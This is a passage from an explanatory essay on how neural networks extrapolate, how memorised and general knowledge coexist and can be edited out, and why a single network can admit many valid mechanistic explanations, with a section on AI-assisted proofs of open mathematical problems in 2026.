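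ReLU networks' tendency to extrapolate linearly is an advantage when the true rule is linear. Suppose the training data follow y = 2x between −5 and 5. At x = 100, a nearest-neighbour method returns 10, the value at the edge of its data. A ReLU network that has learned the line returns about 200, so its predictions are not confined to the range of its data. Xu and colleagues prove that a wide network recovers a linear rule everywhere, given enough data, provided the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In principle, 2d well-chosen examples are enough for d input variables, one in each direction along each axis.

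The condition about directions matters in practice because real data often lack some combinations of features. Xu and colleagues give the example of images in which camels appear only in deserts. The vertebra scans may have a similar gap. Let p be the evidence from the ribs and q the evidence from the kidneys, and suppose that p and q are equal in every training scan and the right answer is p. A linear model trained from zero weights learns ½p + ½q, which fits the training data perfectly. But a patient with no twelfth ribs might have p = 0 and q = 1, and the model would then output ½ instead of 0. The model has learned an exact, global rule, but the rule is wrong for this new combination because p and q never differed in training.

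### Building in the hard part

Xu and colleagues also tried neurons with other activation functions, and found that success beyond the training range depended on whether the network's parts resembled the rule it was learning. Networks with cosine neurons could extend a cosine when they had one or two inputs, but were hard to train with more. Quadratic neurons could extend a quadratic function in a network with two layers but not in one with four, because stacking quadratics produces higher powers.

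This helps explain why graph neural networks, which process items joined by links, can work on much larger graphs than they were trained on. Finding the shortest route to a place v is an example:

distance to v = minimum, over neighbours u, of (distance to u + length of the link from u to v)

Of these two steps, only the addition is linear. If the designers build the minimum into the network, its ReLU parts have to learn only the addition, and what they learn carries over to longer routes. If the network instead adds up messages from all the neighbours, the ReLU parts also have to approximate the minimum, which they can do inside the training range but not outside it. Xu and colleagues prove a simplified version of this claim and support it with experiments on finding shortest paths, finding the largest number of links at any point of a graph, and predicting the motion of interacting bodies.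 With suitable designs and training data, the networks predicted well on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and link lengths.

The designers supplied the minimum here, but the networks still learned from examples to use it, and then applied it to kinds of graphs that were not in those examples. Similarly, the network that Courtois and colleagues designed for filling in rows learned to use a tailored architecture and then handled longer problems than those it was trained on.

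Language models have no such tailored parts, and they can learn a rule whose form is suited only to familiar lengths. The clearest case with a known cause is the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found, whose averaged signal becomes diluted in long lists. A count of unclosed brackets would have worked at any length. The circuit applied the same calculation to every list rather than interpolating between stored lists, but the result was a good substitute for nesting depth only at lengths common in training. Failure on longer inputs therefore doesn't imply that a model lacks rules, and neither do the straight lines of a ReLU network.

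### New mathematics in 2026

Unsolved problems are the hardest test of whether current AI systems can go beyond their training data. In 2026, AI systems solved several that had been open for decades.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which states that all the zeros of a certain function that govern the distribution of the prime numbers lie on one vertical line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of its model Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, but raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can guarantee to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

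On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

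Within hours of each other that same month, Anthropic and OpenAI announced proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that this settles a conjecture from 1979, and that many specialists had seen it as a step towards the larger question of P versus NP.

On 2 December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space maps its axis to itself. In any complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear operation likewise maps some smaller flat space into itself. The problem is whether this also holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, for operations that can't stretch vectors without limit and flat spaces that contain all their limit points. An internal Claude model constructed an operation for which it doesn't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of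 the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal proof from its source files, and the proof passed three different checkers. The audit also notes two 2023 preprints that claimed the opposite answer. A system that could only blend existing writing on the question would have been unlikely to reach the model's answer.

These results show that systems built on neural networks can find answers that weren't already known. The checkers rule out the possibility that the models wrote something that merely resembles a proof. It is harder to say what the results imply about the networks themselves, because the systems did much more than make one prediction.

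The August work is the best documented. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破* (2026), a Chinese news account, Claude first tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They wrote hundreds of short programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. The model produced 31 million tokens in all. The employee who set the task was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement.

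Human guidance played a larger part in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he steered the work towards a promising analogy with a simpler setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted these months of expert-guided work with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. A single prompt removes most of the human guidance, but the model can still reason at length before it answers.

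Long reasoning can take a system well beyond what its network has learned. To add two 50-digit numbers on paper, a person needs only the sums of single digits, with or without a carried 1, which makes 200 cases. A network that had memorised those cases and could work through the columns one at a time could add numbers of any length, so the whole calculation would extrapolate even though each step was a lookup. Someone who holds the local-interpolation view could similarly describe the new proofs as long chains of familiar steps. The ideas in them were certainly familiar to some extent. Alpöge says his argument descends from an earlier one by Stepanov, and Torres cites a number theorist who finds in it most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

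Checking a network's outputs further increases what it can do. If one in every thousand attempts is good, and a reliable test rejects the others, then 5,000 independent attempts will include a good one more than 99% of the time. Checking also allows small mistakes to be corrected. A model that got one line of Lean in 10,000 wrong would make about 1,700 errors in 17 million lines, and any one of them could stop the proof from compiling. A library of that size was very probably tested and corrected as it was written.

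But search and checking aren't enough on their own. An argument with 20 steps and 100 plausible options at each has 10⁴⁰ possible versions, and no system could try more than a tiny fraction of them. To succeed after thousands of attempts, or even billions, the network has to favour good steps in situations that nobody had written about, so its way of choosing steps must itself generalise. The finished proofs don't show whether it does this with something like the rotation algorithm for modular addition, with many overlapping heuristics, or by comparison with similar steps in old proofs. Torres makes a related point about the checks on the Riemann proof, which establish that it is valid but do not explain it.

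Elton's fifth step was that a network without the general rule can't extrapolate. Either the networks behind these proofs hold some general rules, or the step is wrong, at least for a network that can reason at length and test its ideas. His broader picture of deep learning needs revising in either case. The vertebra network, however, marks a bone in a single pass. It can't write out steps or try alternatives, and nothing checks the mark before the doctor sees it, so proofs about prime numbers give little reason to trust it on a patient with an unfamiliar combination of ribs and kidneys.

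## Whether memorised and general knowledge can be told apart inside a network

Language models can generalise beyond their training text, but they can also repeat long passages of it word for word. One network therefore holds both general methods and information about particular examples. If these occupy different parts of the network, a researcher could describe the general part briefly and list the rest, just as one formula and five exceptions describe the spiked parabola. If the same parts hold both, the description of each part needs its own exceptions. For instance, a neuron that generally responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000 might be inactive for one of them because of a single training example.

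### Examples and features in two dimensions

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied memorisation in a network small enough to draw. Its input is a list of 10,000 features. Each feature is zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical example has about ten active features, and the team scaled every example to length 1. The network compresses the example x into two numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

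h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Two numbers can't carry 10,000 independent features, so the network loses most of the information. What it keeps depends on the number of training examples, T.

With small training sets, the network stores each example whole. The positions of the features in the two-dimensional space form a confusing scatter, but the training examples form a regular polygon with one example at each corner. Two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so we can simplify by assuming that none do. If T examples lie at equal intervals round a circle of radius r, then when the network rebuilds one of them, the features of any other example come out, before the bias and ReLU are applied, at r² cos θ times their proper values, where θ is the angle between the two examples. If the bias subtracts r² cos(2π/T) times those values, every other example's features become zero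 or negative, and the ReLU removes them. The right example's features come out at r²(1 − cos(2π/T)) times their proper values, which is exactly right if r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/T)). The radius is about 1.2 for five examples and 22.5 for a hundred.

To measure which kind of item a network represents, Henighan and colleagues calculate how much of a dimension each one has to itself:

D = ‖h‖² / Σⱼ (ĥ · hⱼ)²

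Here ĥ is h scaled to length 1, and j runs over all the training examples. In a polygon with T corners, every example has D = 2/T. The same formula gives D for features. D is larger for the examples when the training set is small, and for a few features when it is large. In the latter case, five of the 10,000 features sit at the corners of a pentagon, and the network largely ignores the others. At sizes in between, neither description holds, and average test loss rises and then falls as the training set grows, which is double descent without any noise in the labels.

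Henighan and colleagues published two replications with their paper. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, found the same three ranges but different boundaries between them. The original networks left the polygon stage at about 700 examples and reached the pentagon at about 5,000, while his left at about 100 and reached it at about 20,000. His test loss in the middle range went as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original, and nobody could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student, found similar shapes and the same bump with a tenth as many features.

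Jermyn also tested two explanations for when features appear. One is that storing examples fails because weight decay keeps the weights too small. Stronger weight decay should then make features appear with less data, but it made no difference. The other is that each feature must appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can distinguish it from the others. Networks trained on features of very different frequencies all switched from storing examples to representing features once each feature had appeared about ten times, though they matched less closely when they had more hidden dimensions.

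A network can also represent both individual examples and general features. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, the network represented it alongside four general features, in place of the usual fifth. Someone looking only at the weights would see five directions of much the same kind, and need the training data to learn that one of them represented a single example.

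Jermyn, Henighan and Olah later corrected part of this account in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). The messy middle range was the result of poor optimisation, which is hard in two dimensions. When they tried a variety of learning rates, they found that storing examples gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, where the best solution abruptly changes to general features. Between about 1,000 and 500,000 examples, the best networks increasingly store clusters of examples that share features. A cluster is more general than an example but less general than a feature, so even in this toy network the distinction between memorised and general knowledge is a matter of degree. The original networks had switched to features with far less data, when storing examples would still have fitted the training set better. They therefore reached the general solution partly because training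 failed to find the best fit.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes a similar middle stage in diffusion models. Models trained on few images reproduce those images, while models trained on many produce new ones. Near the boundary between the two, some outputs match no training image, but the model repeatedly produces close copies of them. Larger models need more training images to reach this boundary.

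### Sorting weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for a statistical difference between the weights that a language model uses for memorised text and the rest. It uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a memorised passage curves steeply in some directions, but those directions differ from passage to passage. For example, if one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, and another has a curvature of 50 for one passage and 0 for the others, their average curvatures are 1 and 0.05. Memorisation should therefore show up in the directions that are flattest when curvature is averaged over a lot of text.

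Their method has three steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For one weight matrix, record the activations that enter it and the gradients of the loss on its output side.
2. Find the main directions v of the activations, with strengths μ, and the main directions u of the gradients, with strengths λ. Each pair gives one component of the matrix, uvᵀ, with an estimated average curvature of λμ.
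3. Rank the components by λμ, keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. At one point late in the network, the flatter half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. The team then edited three late layers, keeping 60% of the curvature. The edit reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which the team had not used to tune the method, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An existing method that learns from examples of the text to be removed did about as well on the training passages (6.0%), but the model could still reproduce 60% of the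 quotations.

The edit affected the model's other abilities to very different degrees.

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out exactly the same reasoning as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit had little effect on recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, but performance on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

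Average curvature measures how widely the model uses a component, so the table isn't a scale from memory to reasoning. A general rule for an uncommon task would also rank low. A component with a curvature of 10 on one token in every thousand and none elsewhere has an average of 0.01, even if it performs flawless addition. Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat directions may contain precise structure such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, so the loss of arithmetic doesn't show whether the model calculates or remembers. The same problem would arise with the vertebra network. A sound rule for patients without twelfth ribs would be useful in only about one scan in twelve, and would rank below an equally general rule for ordinary spines.

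Two further results call for caution. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 19.0 to 22.8. A cruder edit, which removed the weakest components of the weight matrices without measuring curvature, was almost as effective in this model, leaving 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The curvature-based edit had a clearer advantage on quotations in a smaller model, where 28% survived, compared with 40% after the cruder edit.

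Image classifiers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can plant random labels and know which answers the network must have memorised. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of ImageNet's training photographs random labels and edited the trained network in the same way. The edit reduced the share of random labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. Its accuracy rose from 10.5% to 66.5% on the true labels of the same photographs, and from 67.0% to 71.7% on new photographs. So the network could already recognise most of the mislabelled photographs before the edit, but the memorised labels had kept it from giving the true ones.

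A follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, October 2026), showed that the separation depends on the layer examined and the method used. The team added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to CIFAR-10. Keeping only about 45 directions in the network's first layer preserved nearly all its accuracy on photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as the team kept more directions, so no cut-off could separate them.

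They then gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels instead. When they measured curvature on only the correctly labelled photographs, the most curved directions favoured the true classes. When they included the wrongly labelled ones, the separation largely disappeared for the network as a whole, though some single layers still showed it. Dividing the whole network cleanly therefore required knowing in advance which labels were wrong. Bernstein and colleagues, however, applied the same kind of edit to one layer of neurons in small transformers that had memorised a fixed set of regression problems, and recovered about half of the lost ability to solve new problems.

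### Exceptions that use the rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found that disrupting a network's general method also disrupts its memorised answers, which suggests that the memorised answers don't have a separate mechanism. They trained small transformers on two tasks, with 5% of the training answers wrong. One task was to add four-digit numbers. The other was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the model had to work out from its training text that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen.

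The models learned the rule first. At one point in training, the addition model gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled examples. It learned the wrong labels later, but still computed the correct answers internally. The team converted the activations after each layer directly into an answer. After the second-to-last layer, this gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about a tenth. After the last layer, it no longer gave the correct digit and gave the memorised one nearly every time.

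A model that had simply memorised a wrong name as its answer to the question about Adam could give it without identifying Drew, the intermediate person. Du and colleagues tested this causally by removing the information about the intermediate person from the model's activations. This nevertheless made its memorised wrong answers much less likely, and it harmed correct answers to new questions even more. The components needed for correct answers also seemed to be a subset of those needed for memorised ones.

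In the addition model, Du and colleagues could see how an exception worked in a single neuron. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of the correct 7564. One neuron was active for sums of 2,000–4,000 and 7,000–9,000, like the range heuristics Nikankin and colleagues found in larger models. It kept this general pattern after memorisation, but its activation for 3536 + 4028 dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which took away support for the correct answer. They call such adjustments "outlier heuristics".

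*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) ranks the neurons in a network trained on noisy arithmetic by an importance score, to test whether they can be divided into those that generalise and those that memorise. The neuron in Du and colleagues' example would be hard to place in either group because it does both.

The memorised part can still be removed. Du and colleagues took neuron activations from an earlier copy of the addition model, which had learned the rule but not the wrong labels, and put them into the final model. The memorised answers largely disappeared, and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%. So the exceptions depend on the rule much more than the rule depends on them. This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' findings, since they removed the memorised material and checked whether the general abilities survived.

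The evidence for this dependence comes from four- to eight-layer models trained from scratch on narrow tasks. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse if enough of the labels are wrong.

### When one model can do both

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, calculate when a single model can learn a rule and store exceptions without either interfering with the other. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and each label is +1 or −1. A fixed linear rule determines the label for most examples, but a coin flip determines it for a fraction ε. These random labels represent facts that can't be derived from a rule, such as the capital of France. The model must both reproduce them and apply the rule to new inputs.

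A plain linear classifier has to sacrifice one for the other. A kernel machine can do both, and its kernel shows how. For this problem, every kernel they consider behaves like

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is the dot product of two inputs divided by d. For two different inputs, ρ is close to zero and ρ² is negligible, so only the first term matters, and it carries the linear rule. When the model compares an input with itself, ρ is 1 and the second term counts in full. The second term therefore makes each example more similar to itself and to almost nothing else, which is what the 10,000 weak features did in the regression example. It lets the model correct the answer for one example without disturbing its predictions elsewhere.

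The best balance between the two terms, for models trained with squared error, is

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

With 10% random labels, the ratio is about 0.94, and with 50% it is about 5.3. At these ratios, the model reproduces every random label and learns the rule as well as any kernel of this type can. If the second term is weaker, the model needs regularisation to learn the rule that well, which makes it forget some facts. If the second term is stronger, the model keeps all the facts but learns the rule less accurately. Storing facts is also associated with slow learning in these models. Once there is plenty of data, quadrupling it halves their error on the rule, whereas the best possible method would cut the error to a quarter.

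Farné and colleagues also ran the test on real photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 photographs of cars. They trained networks on both, froze the features, and refitted only the final layer with different amounts of regularisation. With untrained features, the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs got many of the cars' labels wrong. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the final layer that did best on cats and dogs still got every car right. However, all the exceptions here were cars, so the picture alone was enough to separate them from the cases the rule covered. In Du and colleagues' addition task, the network can't distinguish a mislabelled sum from any other until it has processed the digits, which may be why its exceptions are so entangled with the rule.

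### How much a language model can store

Such calculations assume that there is room for the exceptions. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the room in language models. They first needed a definition that doesn't count good predictions as memories. A model that correctly completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have stored the answer or worked it out. So they compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the same kind of text. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives a passage x, and q(x) is the reference model's, then

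memorised bits = log₂ max(p(x), q(x)) − log₂ q(x)

If the reference model assigns a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model assigns it 2⁻⁴⁰, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it. If both assign it 2⁻⁴⁰, the count is zero, even if the trained model can reproduce the passage fluently.

To find the most a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. As they added strings, the total number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

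If this figure holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. That leaves 0.002 bits per token, so the model can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of its training text. Even so, if a passage of 48 tokens takes about 3 bits per token to store, the model could hold 200 million such passages, provided that it used its capacity for nothing else.

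Morris and colleagues also trained models on growing amounts of ordinary text. The models memorised more until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, unintended memorisation fell and the models came to rely on patterns that many passages share. Double descent began at the same point, when the dataset contained more information than the model could store.

This doesn't quite match the toy model with two dimensions, where features appeared after each had occurred about ten times in the data, however strongly weight decay limited the weights. Two conditions may be involved. A full memory pushes training towards shared patterns, but each pattern must also occur often enough in the data for the network to learn it. The toy model had ample memory for examples, because a polygon can have any number of corners if the arithmetic is precise enough, so only the second condition would have applied.

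### Which comes first

In modular addition, the network memorised its training pairs long before the algorithm took over, whereas Du and colleagues' models learned the general solution first. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that memorisation and generalisation develop side by side in ordinary language models. They studied the Pythia models and counted a passage as memorised if the final model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

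In the billion-parameter version, the loss on passages the model would eventually memorise separated from the loss on comparable passages within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would memorise, nearly twice the share for the comparison passages. Its score on a basic grammar test first levelled off at about the same time.

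Whether a network memorises or generalises first probably depends on which the data make easier. In Du and colleagues' addition task, 38,000 correct examples all followed the same rule, while each of the 2,000 wrong ones had to be learned separately. The modular addition task had fewer than 4,000 training pairs, and the network needed thousands of passes through them to form its algorithm. A language model's training text contains both common grammatical patterns and passages that recur many times, so the model can start learning the patterns and memorising the passages at the same time.

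Eichin and colleagues also found two kinds of memorised passage. When a passage occurred more than five times in the training text, learning from other text constantly tended to undo the model's memorisation of it, and repetition restored it. Passages that occurred five times or fewer were subject to much less of this interference, so the model could keep them without much repetition.

The team then stopped the model from reciting any of the memorised passages by setting fewer than one in 10,000 of its parameters to zero. This had little effect on its predictions for the comparison passages. The separation looks much sharper than the one Merullo and colleagues achieved, but the team chose the parameters using the same passages they used to test the result. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was also enough to stop the recitation. One head is unlikely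 to store all those passages. More probably, the head carries out a step needed to recite any of them, so the experiment may have blocked access to the memories without erasing them.

### Different tests of separation

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Farné and colleagues would class "Paris is the capital of France" as a fact to be memorised, but it adds nothing to Morris and colleagues' count of memorised bits if the reference model also predicts it. Merullo and colleagues place such facts between recitation and reasoning. A highly predictable passage can pass Eichin and colleagues' recitation test and still contain almost no memorised bits, which is one reason Eichin and colleagues excluded passages with repeating patterns.

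Differences in definition can't fully explain why the findings differ, because a network that reproduces a random label has memorised it under any of these definitions. Merullo and colleagues could remove memorised random labels without reducing accuracy on new photographs, while Du and colleagues found that memorised wrong answers depend on the general circuit. Both results make sense if memorisation depends on the general circuit but the general circuit doesn't depend on memorisation. The task also matters, because a network reciting a passage has no competing correct answer to compute and then override.

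Researchers studying these very different systems agree that one network can hold general methods and specific memories at the same time, and that damaging the memories often leaves much of the general ability intact. They agree less about where the memories are. Eichin and colleagues place most of the learning that produces the memories in the lower layers of Pythia, whereas Merullo and colleagues got their best results in OLMo-2 by editing layers 23 to 25 of 32.

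The one-way dependence suggests explaining a network by describing its general method first, and then the exceptions as changes to that method. For the addition model, this would mean explaining how it adds and then describing 2,000 changes. However, none of the editing methods provides those descriptions. Deleting the flattest directions from a language model removes hundreds of memorised passages at once, and the passages cannot be identified from the deleted numbers.

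## Whether a network has one correct description

Several networks can reach the same accuracy by different mechanisms, so an explanation of one may be false of another. Even a single network with fixed weights can have several explanations that pass the same tests. Both findings cast doubt on the assumption that a network has one general method, which can be explained first and its exceptions afterwards.

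### Equally accurate networks that look in different places

Many different models can be equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Elton thinks the effect occurs with any noisy dataset, and concludes that only a mechanistic explanation helps someone judge how robust a model is.

Models that fit the same noiseless training data can still disagree on new inputs if their starting weights differ. The linear model that learned ½p + ½q, where p is the evidence from the ribs and q the evidence from the kidneys, started with both weights at zero. Training adds the same amount to both weights, so weights that start at (0.6, 0) end at (0.8, 0.2), and weights that start at (0, 0.6) end at (0.2, 0.8). These two models agree on every training scan, where p and q are equal, but for a patient with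 p = 0 and q = 1 they output 0.2 and 0.8.

Elton's real example is a set of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues, 2019) describes five networks trained on different splits of the same data. Their accuracy on a separate test set, averaged over patients and healthy people, was between 86% and 90%. Alzheimer's shrinks the brain's grey matter. To find out what a network relied on, the team therefore searched for a small, smooth area where artificially restoring grey matter made the network classify patients as healthy. They then retrained on one split several times, changing only the random starting weights.

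The areas differed from one network to the next. On a scale where 1 means the same distribution over 120 brain regions, the average similarity was 0.65 between splits and 0.69 between runs that differed only in their starting weights. Within one network, the areas for two different patients were more similar, at 0.80.

The team checked whether an unreliable visualisation method could explain these differences. When they recomputed a network's area using patients from another study, its similarity to the original was between 0.89 and 0.99, which suggests that the method was reliable. They also applied the area found for one network to another network's scans, and the second network still put the probability of Alzheimer's at about 0.8 on average. So the tissue that determined one network's answer often did not determine another's. However, the five most important regions for each split always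 included part of the hippocampus or the tissue next to it. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suspect that the training set was too small for the networks to learn stable features.

### The clock and the pizza

Heat maps show where networks differ but not how their computations differ, which is easier to study in networks trained on modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small networks to add modulo 59. Some networks used the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and others used a method that nobody had described before. Zhong and colleagues call the first method the clock and the second the pizza.

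Both methods start by placing the numbers a and b on a circle, at angles wa and wb. The clock then multiplies their coordinates to get the position of the sum. The pizza never multiplies the inputs together:

1. It averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at the angle t = w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line, though some fall on the opposite side of the centre.
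2. It doubles the angle using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Taking the absolute values also removes the difference between the two sides of the centre. This gives an approximate cosine of the sum's angle:

   α = |cos wa + cos wb|/2 − |sin wa + sin wb|/2

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives an approximate sine, β. The network then scores each answer c with α cos(wc) + β sin(wc), which is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

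The clock's score is cos(w(a + b − c)), without the first factor. That factor makes the pizza's scores depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2 modulo 7, and with one circle the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, either sum | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Pizza, 5 + 4 | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.47 | −0.22 | −0.74 | −0.71 |
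| Pizza, 6 + 3 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

Both methods choose 2, but the pizza method's scores are much closer together for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle. If two numbers are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre, which carries no information about the sum.

This difference allowed Zhong and colleagues to tell the methods apart. They isolated one circle at a time in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A standard transformer behaved as if it used the clock method.

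When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the attention mechanism, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks appeared to use both. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The team left open what the rest were doing. Nanda and colleagues' explanation remains correct for the network they studied, but it does not describe every network that has learned modular addition.

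### Every explanation of a tiny network

The clock and the pizza are different mechanisms in different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network has a single explanation. They used networks small enough that they could test every candidate explanation. One network had two middle layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

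They tested the two usual ways of finding a mechanism. The first starts with the location. It lists every part of the network that computes XOR by itself, then labels each neuron in that part with a logical operation that matches its activations. This gave 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, each with an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. A match counts if copying those neurons' activations from one input to another always changes the output as the algorithm implies. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In total, the two methods produced more than 45,000 explanations of the same network that passed these tests.

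Widening the middle layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. None of these networks had exactly one labelled circuit. Training to a lower loss did not produce a unique explanation either. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

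Many of these alternatives differ less than the totals suggest. In an example that Méloux and colleagues print in full, two of the passing algorithms are "either, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high value means "both" or "not both".

Other alternatives come from the choice of cut-off used to turn a continuous activation into a yes or no. One neuron in the example takes input from two others, called "first" and "second" here. It counts as "first or second" if the cut-off is 0.78 and as "first but not second" if it is 0.99. With the lower cut-off, "first" alone also fits, because it differs from "first or second" only when "second" is true and "first" is false, which never happens. The count of circuits also includes any that only add parts to another working circuit.

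Some of the alternatives are real, however. In the same example, either of two neurons can serve as "A or B", so the network contains a duplicate.

### Alternative circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to a known one. Much of this work studies how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the usual description, the model has 32,491 connections between its components.

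Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for this task, then searched for another while penalising any reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each got every example right with all other connections set to zero. The team went on to find 20 good circuits, and one with only three connections. None of those three was essential, because when the team removed any one of them, the search found another good circuit.

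Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task operate side by side in normal use, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. When they removed either circuit from the full model, the remaining connections got only about 46% of examples right, which is no better than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit was still there. A circuit that works alone may therefore not be a separate mechanism in the full model. The search for circuits may also assemble a solution that the model doesn't normally use, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,200 connections from 32,491.

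Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied the same model and task but varied the analysis. The European Union's AI Act motivated the study, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write an incompatible one. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, what to replace removed activations with and how to measure success, and took every option from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations tried, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved.

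Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that many components, mainly in early layers, produced the behaviour. The next most common (28%) was that a few components, mainly in late layers, produced it. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their connections. When the measure of success, the most influential choice, was held fixed, 59% of pairs still led to different statements.

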